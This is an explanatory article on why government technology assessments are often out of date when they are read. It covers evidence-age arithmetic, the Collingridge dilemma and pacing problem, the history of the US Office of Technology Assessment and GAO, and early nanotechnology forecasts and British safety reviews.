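# Technology assessments that are out of date when published, and the remedies that have been tried

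## How an assessment goes out of date

A technology assessment is a formal study, usually for a government or parliament, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and what policymakers could do about it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, has done these studies since 2002. The deliberately broad definition in GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) covers an innovation's direct, indirect and delayed interactions with society, the environment and the economy, along with their "present and foreseen consequences".

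Technology assessment grew out of public alarm in the 1960s about pollution, industrial accidents and materials such as asbestos. Congress founded the first dedicated body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972 and withdrew its funding in 1995. European parliaments began to set up their own offices in the 1980s. The network linking these offices now has more than twenty members in Europe and beyond, according to a study for the UN's trade and development body (Plekhanov and Lim, 2025, *Technology Foresight and Technology Assessment for Sustainable Development*).

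Lawmakers pay for assessments to learn of harms early enough to prevent them, so timing matters more than in most official writing. An assessment describes a technology as it stood on a particular date, and lawmakers read it later. This delay causes few problems for dams or bridges, but in a field that changes from year to year, an assessment that was accurate when written may no longer describe the technology by then.

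### From commission to use

An assessment usually starts with a request. Members of Congress and congressional committees request many of GAO's assessments. In Germany, committees and parliamentary groups propose topics, the parliament's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) checks whether a study is feasible, and a committee meeting settles the agenda. A proposal can wait a long time at this stage. When Austria opened a nanotechnology research programme in 2003, risk researchers at the University of Vienna suggested an assessment to go with it. The technology ministry funded the resulting project, NanoTrust, in 2007, by which time nanomaterials were visibly reaching the market. The OECD's *Nine Technology Assessment Case Studies* (2023) includes an account by project members.

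Next the team settles the scope. GAO staff do a preliminary literature search, interview a few experts and read the agency's earlier work, then decide which type of the technology to cover, at what level of maturity, in which sectors and over what period. GAO warns its staff that these choices may limit a study's conclusions. The team also makes them before it gathers nearly all of its evidence, so a report's headings are usually older than its facts. GAO advises revisiting the design when circumstances change, which is fairly easy in the second month but much harder in the twelfth, when the questionnaires have gone out and the experts have met.

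Choosing those experts takes time too, because the team needs people who know the field and have no disqualifying stake in it. GAO has a contract with the US National Academies to assemble expert groups, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of parliamentary TA offices. The interviews, literature reviews, surveys, site visits and expert meetings that follow take up much of the time in a long study.

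The evidence cut-off is the date when the team stops taking in new findings, and the publication lag is the time from then until publication. Drafting, checking and review all take place during this lag. GAO staff index and reference the information they have collected, colleagues elsewhere in the agency read the draft, and then outside experts and the federal agencies that supplied information send comments. These steps remove errors about the technology as it stood at the cut-off but seldom update the description. GAO's handbook went through a mild version of the same process. The agency took comments on the first edition until December 2020 and issued the revision on 18 February 2021, after about eleven months of work.

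The total varies widely with the depth of the product. TAB's traditional study ran for two years and delivered its results only at the end. The office is now moving to quicker formats, a change that Plekhanov and Lim call significant. Alongside its full assessments, GAO offers members of Congress analysis in as little as 24 hours and two-page briefs in three months (GAO, 2025). These faster products answer narrower questions. A team with one day cannot convene a panel or run a survey, so it has to rely on earlier work and is limited by that work's cut-off date.

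After an assessment is published, it is used in hearings, bills, budget lines and speeches. The assessors control almost none of this, and the report continues to go out of date while they wait.

### The age of the evidence

Two quantities set how old the evidence is when somebody reads it. Call the publication lag $L$. Call the time between one edition and the next, the update interval, $T$. On the day of publication the cut-off is already $L$ in the past. On the last day before the next edition it is $L + T$ in the past. A reader who opens the current edition on a random day therefore meets evidence with an average age of

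$$L + \frac{T}{2}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that an assessment is published 6 months after its evidence is collected and a new edition comes out every 24 months. While an edition is current, its evidence is between 6 and 30 months old, and 18 months old on average.

Whether 18 months matters depends on the field. One way to express this is to give each field's findings a half-life $h$, the time after which half of them no longer hold. The share still valid at age $a$ is then $2^{-a/h}$. The table applies this to the invented assessment for a slow field and a fast one.

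| Age of the evidence | Still valid, half-life of five years | Still valid, half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (publication day) | 93% | 71% |
| 18 months (average) | 81% | 35% |
| 30 months (last day before the new edition) | 71% | 18% |

In this example the slow field's report on its very last day is exactly as sound as the fast field's report on the morning it comes out. (Averaging the share over the whole two years, instead of taking the share at the average age, gives 38% for the fast field in place of 35%, because the curve flattens as it falls.)

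Under this formula, cutting a month from the publication lag lowers the average age of the evidence by a month, while cutting a month from the update interval lowers it by half a month. Even if an office published new editions continuously, a six-month lag would leave readers with evidence six months old, and in the fast field at most 71% of findings would still be valid. Keeping 90% valid there would require an average age below two months. A committee that dissolves after a single report never updates it, so its evidence keeps getting older.

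The half-life is a fairly crude simplification. Radioactive atoms decay independently and at a constant rate. Findings do neither, since a whole group of them can go out of date on the day a company releases a new product, while others last for decades. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, a July 2026 audit of AI research, Iacono (2026) uses the term only as a metaphor and estimates no decay rate. Iacono instead asks how far each claim depends on the current system. Accuracy scores, rankings and statements that a machine cannot do something are fragile. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, OpenAI reported 33.2% for its model GPT-4o and 74.9% for its successor GPT-5, though the test conditions also changed between the two. Findings about how much people trust a system, or how an office reorganises around it, may hold up for longer. A single report therefore contains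 claims that go out of date at very different rates, and any one value of $h$ blends them.

The delay begins before the cut-off, because assessors mostly read published research, which has its own lag. The best measurements of this lag concern large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) collected 1,845 comparative evaluations of such models that appeared between 2023 and November 2026 and recorded the age of the newest model in each. That model was a median of 474 days old at publication. For 545 journal articles with a usable submission date, the model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and the journal's process added a median of 137 days. Faster peer review would therefore remove only the smaller part of the delay. In 2026, 97% of the evaluations whose model had an identifiable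 successor came out after that successor's release, up from 69% in 2023.

If the invented assessment relied on typical journal articles, all published on its cut-off date, the average reader would be learning about systems released almost three years earlier. That is 18 months plus Gabashvili's median for journal articles of 504.5 days, or nearly 17 months. Preprints, which are posted online before peer review, would shorten the gap, but fewer people have checked them. Gabashvili's median for preprints was 218 days, and the median for Iacono's 14 preprints was only 56. Gabashvili's larger sample is the safer guide because Iacono picked 40 records by hand for variety, but Gabashvili's also leans towards medical studies and is not a census.

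Gabashvili and Iacono both insist that an evaluation of an old model remains valid evidence about that model. These ages do not prove that any result is wrong, but as an evaluation gets older, it can be used to answer fewer questions about the present.

### Four kinds of failure

The arithmetic applies to stale facts, which a newer edition can correct. A report can also fail because its categories no longer fit, because an event overturns its conclusion, or because nobody acts on it even though it is sound. A newer edition helps much less with these problems.

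An assessment's categories go out of date when the technology under study changes. The Austrian assessors began with "nanotechnologies", a loose term for materials, processes and devices at very small scales. Two decades later the discussion had largely moved to "advanced materials", a category that only partly overlaps with the old one. Iacono describes a similar problem in AI. A model's name used to identify roughly what a researcher had tested. Once a vendor adds search, memory, other software tools and automatic switching between models, the same name can refer to quite different systems, and a table of scores by model name loses part of its meaning even if the scores are only a week old. Repeating fixed questions on a schedule makes an assessment's answers comparable between editions, but it also preserves questions that have stopped making sense.

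A single event can overturn an assessment within days. Suppose a committee concludes that no doctor will attempt some procedure for at least ten years, and within a month of publication a clinic announces that it has performed it. The committee's facts may all have been correct at the cut-off, and most may still be correct, but its advice depended on the one that failed. A half-life doesn't capture this kind of change, because the average validity of the findings barely moves. It helps if the committee can reconvene quickly, or if the report names in advance the events that would change its conclusion.

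Inaction is probably the most common failure, and the least technical. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that technology assessment and environmental impact assessment have rarely achieved their original aim of informing collective decisions in advance. Instead, they have moved to easier questions or become procedural requirements. The article attributes this to a mismatch between an innovation's benefits, which tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to particular people, and its harms, which tend to be delayed, diffuse and shared. An assessor can therefore be quick and right and still lack political support. Assessment offices also find it hard to show that their work has an effect. TAB reports that its studies often come up in parliamentary debates and that German ministries have adopted some of its recommendations, but Plekhanov and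 Lim add that the impact of any one project is often difficult to trace.

### Too early, too late

Assessing a technology sooner does not solve the problem, as the British historian of science David Collingridge explained in 1980. Controlling a technology takes both knowledge of its harmful effects and the power to change it. Early on, people have the power to change it but don't yet know its effects. By the time they have seen the effects, firms, workers and customers have built their affairs around the technology and resist changing it. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes Collingridge as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is plain, change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

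An assessment made in a technology's first years has little evidence to draw on, so its conclusions rely on forecasts. One made ten years later has excellent evidence, but its readers have fewer options left.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the strongest version of this argument, that control is impossible, is plainly false. Industrial countries have cut air pollution and made flying extremely safe. Control was easiest where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, since an engineer who knows what a new engine burns can predict much of what comes out of the exhaust. It also worked where precaution is built into the equipment and routines, as in aviation and nuclear power, and where the danger comes from the research itself. It went badly for newly identified mechanisms of harm, for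 risks that depend heavily on how people behave, and for capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. Even where control succeeded, regulators usually acted after the technology was in use. Manufacturers had put millions of dirty cars on the road before the clean-up started.

Gary Marchant, an American legal scholar, was more pessimistic than Collingridge, who had described a sequence that any technology might pass through. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), Marchant argued that technologies develop faster and faster while legislatures gridlock, regulation hardens and courts move slowly. As the gap widens, some problems end up under obsolete rules, and others get no meaningful oversight at all. This claim is usually called the pacing problem, after the subtitle of the volume in which the chapter appeared, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies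 and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*, which Marchant edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. Later writers have used it to explain why even good rules go out of date. *Regulatory Vigilance in a Changing World* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, links it to the legal scholar Cristie Ford's observation that innovation has a "persistently corrosive effect" on how well regulation fits.

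The Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses doubts that speed is the right thing to look at. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she objects to describing law and technology as runners in a race whose positions could be measured. Most inventions cause no legal trouble. An electric can opener needs no new statute, and she points out in an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, that killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder. Trouble arises when a technology makes new kinds of conduct possible, and she sorts it into four types. People may call for a special law. They may be unsure how an existing law applies, as when American lawyers asked whether data in a computer counted as "writing". An old rule may cover too much or too little because its drafters never imagined the new practice. Or the reason for a rule may have disappeared. Only the last type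 is obsolescence in the ordinary sense. The other three depend on whether the old categories fit the new conduct, and a rule can fit badly even if the technology has not changed for thirty years.

This is a good argument about law, and much of it applies to assessments too. A panel that updates its figures every month can still be out of date if it reports them under headings from five years ago. But speed also matters. The evaluations that Gabashvili counted went out of date because developers released new models within months, and a lawmaker who wants to know what such systems can do now needs current facts. Marchant and Bennett Moses are best read as describing different failures. Which one matters more varies from case to case, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

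Anticipatory governance is an attempt to escape Collingridge's trap without claiming to predict the future. It means preparing institutions to steer a technology while it is still emerging, through foresight, public engagement and social scientists who work alongside laboratory researchers. Its best-known theorist is the American political scientist David Guston, whose earlier work with Sarewitz used the phrase for something they thought impossible. *Real-time technology assessment* (Guston and Sarewitz, 2002) called the spread of technology "largely unpredictable, and thus not subject to anticipatory governance". Guston's later work gave the phrase its positive meaning, though the core of the idea was already in that article. Guston and Sarewitz noted that nobody can predict a particular hurricane far ahead, yet building codes, land-use rules and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage.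 Similarly, a central bank adjusts interest rates in small steps and watches what happens. They wanted technology policy to work in the same way, with many small, reversible decisions, continuous attention to the results, and social research under way from the first day of the laboratory work (the "real-time" assessment of the title).

Preparation of this kind means the assessor doesn't have to be right about the distant future, but it makes being late more harmful. Guston and Sarewitz acknowledge that steering by small corrections depends on good monitoring, just as a central bank would set interest rates badly if its inflation figures were 18 months old. Preparation also leaves in place the second horn of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of changing an established technology, because somebody with authority still has to make each correction against the people who would rather not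 change.

### Three tests of keeping pace

Bennett Moses complains that people who say the law cannot "keep up" rarely define what that would mean. The same is true of complaints about out-of-date assessments. Three tests seem to cover what a government needs from an assessment it commissions.

The evidence in an assessment must be current. Checking this means comparing the lag and the update interval with how fast the field changes, and looking hardest at the claims that depend on the newest systems. Evidence with an average age of 18 months could be acceptable for the chemistry of the upper atmosphere but far too old for the abilities of a chatbot. The headings must be current too, because an edition whose questions no longer match the technology fails even if its numbers are recent.

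Readers need to be able to tell how current the evidence is. Making this clear takes little effort but is rare, at least in AI research. Of Iacono's 40 records, 7 identified the tested model precisely and 3 clearly reran part of their evaluation on a successor. Iacono recommends that authors date their claims in the sentence itself. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" stays true, whereas "large language models achieve 68%" may be false by the time it is in print. An assessment can likewise avoid misleading readers as it ages by printing a cut-off date, noting what changed between cut-off and publication, and numbering its versions while keeping the old text available.

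Decisions must also use the assessment, and it helps to separate the assessor's delay from the government's. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), a paper on robots that run on general AI models, proposes measuring reporting latency separately from the time institutions then take to respond. If a parliament receives a current report and legislates four years later, faster reporting would not fix the delay. Evidence of use is the hardest to find. Mentions in debates are weak evidence, since a politician can cite a study to support a decision already made. A dated decision is much better evidence if it adopts one of the assessment's options and officials had not settled on that option before reading the assessment.

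## The US Office of Technology Assessment and its successors

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress ran from the early 1970s to 1995, is still the usual example of an assessor whose reports came too late. That complaint is better supported than most, because in 1993 OTA's staff tried to measure how long their studies took.

### From early warning to answering requests

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, began promoting technology assessment in 1966 because he was worried about pollution and wanted Congress to be able to anticipate the good and bad effects of new technologies. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces how the idea narrowed on its way into law. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of technology, even past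 ones, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Industry critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that he had no plan to regulate every gadget. He and his allies increasingly presented the proposed office as a source of independent facts for Congress, which got most of its technical advice from the agencies that were asking it for money.

The act, which President Nixon signed in October 1972, required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. But the office could start a study only when a committee chair asked for one, or when its director or its governing board of members of Congress decided on one. Kunkle concludes that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that it became an information agency, with little left of the early-warning idea.

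This design probably made late reports more likely. A committee chair who asks about a technology has usually heard complaints about it already, so by Collingridge's reasoning some of the easy opportunities to control it have passed before the study begins. There were exceptions. A lawsuit over whether a cell line belonged to the patient it came from or the scientist who developed it prompted a request for *Ownership of Human Tissues and Cells*, which OTA published in March 1987, three years before the court ruled.

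### How long a study took

The board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. Once it approved a request, OTA put together a small team and an outside advisory panel, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts through several rounds of external review. *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), an internal review by five staff members, examined 18 finished reports. The average team had four people, and 11 of the 18 studies cost between $300,000 and $600,000. The average report was 254 pages long, but most of the congressional staff interviewed for the review had time to read only the summary.

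The reviewers put the average time from the board's approval to publication at 26 months, with a range from about six months to more than 36. They called these figures unreliable because OTA kept imprecise records and some projects started long after approval. The sample also wasn't random, since managers had picked the reports as examples of good analysis. Still, nobody seems to have disputed the rough size of the average. A Congress lasts 24 months, so a report that took the average time would have come out during the next Congress even if the board had approved it on the first day of the current one.

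Congressional staff told the reviewers that reports often arrived too late for the committee sessions at which members amend bills. The reviewers agreed but thought that committees that requested them too late were partly to blame. They also found that several laws drew on OTA work published up to five years earlier.

OTA could finish a study in less than its usual two years. One person wrote *Exploring the Moon and Mars* in six or seven months for about $50,000, and *Improving Automobile Fuel Economy* took 15 months. Reviewers and congressional staff rated both reports as good. Both studies had experienced project directors who already knew something about the subject, which suggests that an ordinary team spent much of its two years learning the field.

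The reviewers also compared 13 reports that began from a problem, such as how to cut fuel consumption, with five that began from a technology and examined its likely effects. On a five-point scale, the problem reports scored 4.1 for their account of the issue and 3.0 for their policy options, compared with 3.1 and 2.3 for the technology reports. The reviewers acknowledged that five reports are too few to prove anything, but they wondered whether analysts find it easier to understand current problems than to anticipate future ones. If so, OTA was weaker at anticipating the effects of new technology, which was the job Congress had created it to do.

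### Why Congress closed it

OTA published about 750 documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). That total includes background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings, so there were far fewer full assessments. In fiscal year 1995, its last full year, OTA had $21.3 million and a legal ceiling of 143 employees. Republicans had just won control of both houses of Congress and promised to shrink the government, starting with the legislature's own agencies. For 1996, they gave OTA only enough money to close down.

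Many people have since treated lateness as the reason Congress closed OTA. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said in 2001 that OTA's reports too often "came well after the decisions had been made". Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, in effect replied in 2006 that the reports were so timely that many were still useful. Holt's remark defends the reports' durability, but a report on nuclear waste, for example, can stay accurate for a decade even if it was published a month after the vote.

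In the 1995 debate, however, the main argument for closing OTA was duplication. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but said that other agencies were doing "very much the same thing". He named the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). OTA's defenders pointed out that GAO employed auditors and that the Research Service was busy with requests from individual members. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, later added that the National Academies, the other obvious substitute, generally deliver a consensus on what Congress should do, whereas many members want to see the options and choose for themselves.

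Events after the closure support the defenders, because Congress would hardly have noticed it if others had been doing the same work. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a short time, then went back to using them as often as before, and GAO published no technology assessment until 2002.

The charge that OTA was biased is harder to settle. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, a favourite project of President Reagan, and OTA refused. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA's staff of trying to discredit the programme. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him to let it stand, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence.

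The 1993 reviewers tried to judge objectivity across many reports and mostly showed how difficult that is. They and a group of former congressional staff read the same ten reports. Each group found lapses of objectivity in five, but the two groups agreed on only four of the ten verdicts, fewer than the five expected on average if each had chosen five reports at random. The review's figures do give some support to one complaint, since only three of the 18 reports offered any option that would reduce the federal government's role. That is partly to be expected from an office advising Congress, but a Republican reader could reasonably have noticed it.

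Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that OTA earned trust across the parties but that too few members ever used it. The record is more mixed, since 19 House committees and 16 Senate committees asked for studies between 1985 and 1993. But requests came from chairs, and most members had no direct way to ask for a study. Slow reports would have made this worse, and they probably lost OTA supporters over many years, leaving it with too few when Congress moved to cut its budget.

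### "Mapping Our Genes"

One of the 18 reports in the internal review tested OTA on a technology that was about to change quickly. By 1987 an argument among biologists had reached Congress: should the government pay to map human genes and read the sequence of all three billion or so chemical units of human DNA, and who should run the work? OTA published *Mapping Our Genes* in April 1988, with the subtitle *Genome Projects: How Big? How Fast?*

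The timing illustrates both main charges against the office. The National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, had published its own report on the same subject in February. According to The Scientist's *NAS Report*, it strongly called for an immediate, large programme. OTA's report came two months later, on a question that another body had already answered. But the Research Council made the case for the project, while OTA compared ways of organising it. Congress could give one agency the lead, in practice either the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the Department of Energy, set up a task force of several agencies or a national consortium that included companies, or leave coordination to the agencies and supervise them. The internal reviewers singled out this comparison, which looked at earlier programmes and set out the case for and against each arrangement,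 as a model for other teams.

Even *Mapping Our Genes* was read as making a recommendation. A summary in a journal of health technology assessment reported that OTA thought a task force of several agencies would work best. Either OTA leaned towards one of its own options or the summariser read more into the comparison than was there.

Fifteen years later, the forecasts of the period had a mixed record:

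| Question | Expectation in the late 1980s | What had happened by 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Some $3 billion | About $2.7 billion, in 1991 dollars |
| Time | About 15 years | 13 years from the official start in 1990 |
| Number of genes | About 100,000 | Estimates had fallen to well under half of that |
| Method | Map the chromosomes, then sequence mapped pieces | The public project did this; a private rival skipped the map |
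| Who would run it | NIH or the Department of Energy, or a joint body | Both agencies, with NIH in the lead and partners abroad |

The figures for cost and genes come from The Scientist's *Genome Project Planners Vie For Leadership*, written soon after OTA's report. They were common assumptions in the field, not OTA's own calculations, but a member of Congress would have heard them at the time.

OTA's framing lasted better than the biology. It described the immediate aim as building tools for the genetics of the next century, and the project did this. Scientists released a draft sequence in 2001 and finished the work in April 2003, and by then researchers were treating the sequence as a starting point. OTA had also identified the right candidates to run the project. Late in 1988 NIH and the Department of Energy agreed to work together, so on this question, at least, the report came before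 the decision. (Whether it influenced the decision is another matter, since both agencies were already competing for the work.)

The private rival, Celera, was harder to foresee. The company, founded in 1998, broke the whole genome into fragments, sequenced them and used computers to reassemble them. Its arrival pushed the public project to speed up. None of the four arrangements in OTA's report included a company racing the government, and OTA could hardly have assessed one ten years earlier. OTA closed three years before Celera was founded, so no later edition corrected the report.

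### The Government Accountability Office takes over

Congress revived technology assessment in 2001, when it told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment and report to the Senate by 15 June 2002. GAO chose biometric technologies for border control, such as fingerprint and face recognition, and consulted 35 outside experts at two meetings. The report came out in November 2002, five months after the deadline, but it took much less time than the average OTA assessment.

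After that, the work grew slowly. Congress never passed a statute for GAO's assessments and relied on instructions in the reports that accompany spending bills. In 2004 Senate appropriators limited assessments to topics that the leaders of both houses supported. Congress provided $2.5 million for fiscal year 2008, then gave no direction from 2011 to 2014. GAO had published 16 assessments by the end of 2019, fewer than one a year.

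That year GAO formed a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. It planned to expand the team from 49 staff to 70 within the year and eventually to between 100 and 140. That would roughly match OTA's old size, though the team also audits federal science programmes. A 2018 Washington Post editorial had warned that GAO's culture centred on audits and investigations. Analysts at the American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that GAO's reports contained few policy options and that the agency lacked OTA's in-house expertise.

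GAO has partly addressed the timing problem by offering one-day answers and three-month briefs alongside its full assessments. OTA also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice, but its critics judged it by its big reports, and Congress could not request a short version of a report that included the policy options. GAO's staff can now tell a committee which kind of answer will arrive before a vote.

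GAO's work on AI shows the limits of faster drafting, which cannot supply information that companies don't disclose. In April 2025 GAO published a full assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. It warned that firm statements about the risks were difficult because the technology was changing quickly and developers did not disclose some key technical information. In September GAO published a short explainer on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

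In a 2019 study ordered by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration pointed to a different bottleneck, which was that fewer committee staff were available to read GAO's work. Their number had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Research Service and adding a science adviser's office to help Congress absorb what it already received. It did not evaluate a revival of OTA. One panel member explained that he doubted support for a revived OTA would last, because Congress had chosen not to revive it for 25 years.

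### Attempts to revive the old office

OTA still exists legally. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the 1972 act, so reviving it would take only an appropriation and a new board and director. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out.

Several bills have since tried to reform the office as well as fund it. A bill in the 2019–2020 Congress would have renamed it the Congressional Office of Technology and let any member request a study, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. It also emphasised faster assessments and avoiding overlap with GAO and the Research Service, responding to old complaints about lateness, duplication and narrow access. A 2022 bill with 32 sponsors, all Democrats, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*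 (2022). The 2023 Senate version had a Republican sponsor, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, alongside the Democrat Ben Ray Luján, according to LegiScan, but it did not advance either.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the latest bill in the House in late October 2026 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and three other Democrats. The case for it now rests largely on AI. Kate Kohn argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) that members of Congress without technical advisers of their own end up relying on draft bills from the companies they mean to regulate.

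*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, and that some of its staff could be scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry, serving for up to a year. These two provisions may conflict. OTA's quickest good report took about six months and came from a long-serving director who knew the field, while a newcomer on a one-year posting would have little earlier work to draw on. The bill does not specify its funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of OTA's inflation-adjusted budget in its last full year. When Takano introduced the bill, Congress had about two months left to pass it.

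## Nanotechnology, 2001 to 2022

Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres wide. Substances can behave differently at this scale. Gold, which is normally almost unreactive, becomes a useful catalyst. When President Clinton launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000, Congress had already closed OTA and had not yet turned to GAO, so it had no independent office to assess the field. Officials and consultants with an interest in promoting nanotechnology supplied many of the early forecasts.

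### A trillion dollars by 2015

The best-known forecast, that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015, came from a 2001 report edited by Mihail Roco, the programme's chief architect at the National Science Foundation, and William Bainbridge. According to *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, an early account of the programme, the trillion dollars covers all products that nanotechnology would affect within 10 to 15 years, and the estimate is based on information from industry. Later users dropped that qualification. In *Nanosciences and Nanotechnologies* (2007), the Council for Science and Technology, the British government's senior science advisers, cited the 2001 report for a trillion-dollar "market for nanotechnologies". The estimate was then about seven years old, and the council repeated it unchanged in a review meant to check whether policy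 was up to date.

Estimates of the nanotechnology market depended mostly on what the forecaster counted. Lux Research, a consultancy, put global sales at $158 billion for 2004. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), $146 billion of that came from established materials and processes, and less than $13 billion from new ones. Lux expected sales from the new technologies to rise 200-fold to $2.6 trillion in 2014, when they would be in every computer, 23% of drugs and 21% of cars. Such totals presumably included the full price of a car with a nanoscale coating. *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, published by the trade news site Nanowerk, describes consultancies competing to publish ever larger forecasts, the highest being $2.95 trillion by 2015.

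On its own terms, Roco's forecast seems to have done quite well. Slides by Roco (2012) show a world market of about $250 billion in 2009, growing about 25% a year. Six more years at that rate would give about $950 billion in 2015. But a legislator could have learned very little from the forecast even if it came exactly true, because it combined products with nothing in common except the size of some component.

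Roco also forecast that products would advance along his curve through "generations" of increasing complexity. The first would be passive nanostructures, such as coatings and particles whose properties stay fixed, followed by active nanostructures, which change during use, and then whole systems designed from nanoscale parts. Most of the examples in the British advisers' 2007 review, such as sun cream, self-cleaning windows and carbon nanotubes in tennis rackets, belong to the passive generation. Hopes for medicine were higher. Electronic Design, a trade magazine, carried a forecast that by 2015 doctors might conceivably detect and treat tumours in their first year, which they still cannot do for most cancers.

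In 2000 the software entrepreneur Bill Joy warned in Wired that self-replicating machines could bring disaster. In the popular version, known as "grey goo", tiny machines copy themselves without limit and consume everything on the planet. Guston and Sarewitz thought the US government's promises were as excessive as Joy's warnings. In 2004, in the first serious assessment of the fear, Britain's national academies of science and engineering found no evidence that anyone would develop such machines in the foreseeable future. None of the industry representatives they met had raised the subject. The academies' judgement still holds more than twenty years later.

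### The British report and its two-year review

Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, had commissioned the academies' study in June 2003. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published it in July 2004, after 13 months, half the time an average OTA study took. They narrowed the safety question to one regulators could act on. They concluded that most nanotechnologies posed no new risk and that nearly all the concern was about free manufactured particles and tubes, meaning those not fixed in or to another material.

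Very few researchers had studied what happens when people inhale these particles, so the academies reasoned from air pollution and mineral dusts. Chemical reactions happen at surfaces, and a tenfold cut in a particle's diameter gives ten times as much surface for the same weight. The academies therefore expected at least some nanoparticles to be more toxic, gram for gram, than larger particles of the same chemical. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolls of carbon a few nanometres wide, might even act like asbestos fibres. The academies rejected a moratorium but recommended that:

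- factories and laboratories treat free nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous and try to keep them out of waste
- nobody use free nanoparticles to clean up polluted land or water until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks
- regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if the ordinary form was already on the market
- an expert committee assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products, with the label naming them
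- the government pay most of the cost of a research centre on toxicity and exposure, at £5–6 million a year for ten years

The centre mattered most, because the other measures were stopgaps until there was more evidence. People were then exposed to free nanoparticles mainly in a few workplaces and through some cosmetics, so the academies were working in the early phase of Collingridge's dilemma. They wrote that research "must keep pace with the future development of nanomaterials" and asked for independent reviews after two and five years.

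In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2005), ministers promised a review of safety rules, a cross-government group to coordinate research, a consultation on how companies could disclose their safety tests, and public dialogue. They also accepted the two reviews proposed for 2007 and 2010. They did not set up the centre, and relied mainly on the research councils, which choose among whatever proposals academics submit.

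The Council for Science and Technology found in March 2007 that this had failed. Over five years the government had spent about £3 million on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials, or £0.6 million a year, roughly a tenth of what the academies had recommended. Meanwhile, the trade ministry was spending £90 million over six years on bringing nanotechnologies to market. The coordinating group had identified 19 research priorities but had no money for any of them. Basic toxicology is seldom novel enough to win a competitive grant, and the Council wrote that safety "should not depend on whether an academic wins a highly competitive research grant".

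Companies were not supplying much safety data either. The environment ministry opened a voluntary reporting scheme in September 2006, but only three organisations had submitted data by the first quarterly report. Between March and November of that year, an American inventory of consumer products sold as nanotechnology grew from 212 entries to 356. The academies had already told the Council in the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006) that Britain had lost its early lead.

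The Council nevertheless judged the 2004 report "fully valid", since no development had raised a new issue. In toxicology, however, the Council thought that understanding had barely improved in two years, so the report was still current largely because the research that would have replaced it had not been done.

The review helped in one respect. The academies had set a date for it in their recommendations, so the government had to account publicly for its spending while the field was still new, but the review could not make the government spend more.

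### Defining a nanomaterial

Regulators also needed to know which products their rules would cover, and product labels were unreliable. In March 2006 about 100 people in Germany needed hospital treatment after using an aerosol sealant called Magic-Nano. German investigators found no nanoparticles in it. In 2009 the European Parliament asked for a science-based definition of nanomaterials, and the European Commission produced one in 2011.

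The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* defines a nanomaterial as a natural, incidental or manufactured material containing particles, loose or clumped together, of which at least 50% by number have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. The recommendation is not binding, but lawmakers can copy its definition into law.

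Counting particles rather than weighing them makes a large difference, because weight grows with the cube of the diameter. A grain one millimetre across is $10^4$ times as wide as a 100-nanometre particle, so it weighs as much as $(10^4)^3 = 10^{12}$ of them. A powder with equal numbers of particles 50 and 500 nanometres across is a nanomaterial because half of its particles are in the range, although those particles make up only $1/(1+10^3)$, or about 0.1%, of its weight.

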